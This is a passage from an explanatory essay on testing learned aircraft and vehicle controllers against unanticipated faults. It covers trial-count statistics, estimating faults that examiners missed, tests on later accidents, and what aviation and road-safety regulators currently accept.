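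GPT-5.5's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 97.0% to 74.5% when the tasks were altered, and the average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Models that were better at the original tasks did not always lose less. Telling the models what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that they could often have adapted if they had diagnosed the problem. Training on other altered tasks also helped the models handle changes they had not seen.

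GPT-5.5 generated the changes in these tests, and Singh and colleagues discarded any task that it could not solve at least once, so its score may be inflated. A hidden-fault trial would have the same weakness if the examiners used the controller under test to decide which faults were survivable.

Newer models may do better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once GPT-6 Astra had worked out how an unfamiliar game behaved, it generally needed about as few actions as people, and sometimes fewer. The comparison covers only the levels it completed, but it is still evidence that a general-purpose model can learn new rules from little experience, although a wrong move in a game does far less harm than one in an aircraft.

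### How many faults a trial needs

Suppose a controller recovers from a fraction p of the faults that the examiners might choose. Its chance of recovering from n of them in a row is pⁿ. If p is 0.9, the chance of recovering from all 29 faults in a test is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a worse controller has a smaller chance. Recovering in 29 out of 29 trials therefore supports a recovery rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The 3/n bound follows from the same reasoning, with hours in place of faults.

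The number of trials rises quickly for stronger claims, and also if the examiners allow some failures:

| Recovery rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Requiring a perfect score can reject good controllers. One that recovers from 99% of faults has a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. With 61 trials and two permitted failures, it would have a 98% chance of passing. The organisers must choose one of these rules before testing starts. If they kept adding trials after each failure until the controller passed, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

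The trials must also use separately chosen faults. If a controller survives 29 flights with the same jammed rudder in different winds, those flights are evidence that it can handle that rudder, but they test only one fault.

Comparing a controller with human crews takes a different calculation, because only faults that one survives and the other doesn't help show which is better. Suppose there are 20 such faults. If the controller and the crews were equally good, the controller would survive 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. If their results differed on a quarter of all faults, the examiners would need to test about 80 faults to get those 20.

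Because the examiners cause the faults, nobody has to wait years for them to occur. But a 90% recovery rate is modest by aviation's standards. In the earlier example, unanticipated faults occurred once every 100,000 hours. A controller that failed on 10% of them would fail once every million hours, 1,000 times the target rate of once every billion. Meeting the target would require a recovery rate of 99.99%, and demonstrating that rate would require recovering from about 30,000 faults in a row. Human crews would almost certainly fail such a test too. Hidden-fault trials are therefore much better suited to showing that a controller outperforms the alternative than that it meets an absolute target.

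### Faults that the examiners cannot invent

These calculations apply only to the kinds of fault that examiners can think of and reproduce. Examiners in 2007 would probably not have included the Boeing 777's ice blockage. A controller might recover from 99% of the faults they can imagine and do much worse on others, and more trials by the same examiners would not reveal this weakness.

Having several independent teams of examiners list possible faults would weaken this objection, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults they all missed. Suppose one team lists 40 kinds of fault, a second lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team thought of half the first team's faults. If it also thought of half of all possible faults, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams listed 70, so they missed about 30. Ecologists use the same method to estimate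 animal populations.

The true number of missing faults is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to think of the same ones. Teams that included mechanics, pilots and accident investigators might overlap less in the faults they list, though there may still be some that none of them would think of.

The examiners can learn more by comparing the controller's score on faults that every team listed with its score on faults that only one team thought of. If it does as well on the second group, it will more plausibly cope with faults that no team thought of. If its score drops from 95% on the first group to 60% on the second, the examiners should expect 60% or less on unanticipated faults.

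Real accidents offer a stronger test. The builders could give a frozen copy of the controller to an independent body, which would later test it on faults from accidents that happened after it received the copy. No examiner would have to imagine the faults, and the builders could not have trained on them. If investigators described ten suitable faults a year, collecting 29 would take about three years.

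This test would be slow, and engineers would have to add each new fault to the simulator once they understood it. Accident records leave out many failures that crews handled, so the examiners should include incidents that ended safely. The builders would probably have replaced the controller by the time the examiners had enough cases, so the result would be more useful for judging the training method than for judging the version on sale.

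### What regulators accept

Aviation and road-safety standards rely mainly on analysis and documentation, and none of the main ones requires a hidden-fault trial. For large passenger aircraft, FAA rules require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as one per billion flight hours. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Developers show compliance by analysing the design part by part, which can miss an unlisted fault. The FAA's roadmap for AI sets out principles for approving learned systems, starting with lower-risk uses, but it sets no pass mark for unanticipated faults.

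The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning is more detailed. It covers systems that assist or work with people and whose models stop learning before approval. Developers must define the conditions in which the model may operate and monitor whether it stays within them. The guidance leaves more autonomous systems, reinforcement learning and learning in service for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications. A controller that learned to fly by trial and error and kept learning in service therefore has no established route to approval from either agency.

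Driverless-car developers often use UL 4600, a voluntary standard that requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard also requires independent assessment and continued measurement on the road, but no fixed number of miles or tests. A hidden-fault trial could serve as evidence in a safety case.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although no part has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. Developers following ISO 21448 are expected to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable, but they still have to argue that they have searched hard enough for the unknown ones.

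Neither road standard bans learning in service. But if cars changed their own driving rules, their developer would face the same difficulty as in aviation, because there would be no fixed version to assess.

### Results that should change minds

A sceptic who thinks learned controllers mostly repeat their training should reconsider if a frozen controller recovers from 59 of 61 hidden, survivable faults of new kinds. The result would be more persuasive if the controller also beat ordinary crews and a conventional autopilot, scored equally well on every team's faults, and behaved the same way on real hardware. A sceptic could still object that somebody had imagined the faults, but an equally good record on later accidents would largely answer that. A sceptic who rejects even that record should say what evidence would be enough.

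One success on a level 4 fault would also matter if the action that worked was absent from training and the controller succeeded again after the examiners rearranged the machine. It would show that a learned controller can find a new means of control, but not how often it will.

Supporters of trusting learned controllers should reconsider if a controller recovers from 95% of the faults its builders choose but only 60% of those outsiders choose. They should also reconsider if a simple rule does equally well, as in the wildfire contest, or if recoveries that work in the simulator fail on real machines. It would be worse still if each round of training fixed the faults from the previous trial without improving the score on the next set of faults, as happened to some extent with KataGo's repairs.

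The results may well be mixed. A controller might beat human crews when control surfaces are weak or stuck but do worse when the usual controls are gone. Sceptics and supporters would then both have reason to accept the controller for the first group of faults and keep a pilot for the second.
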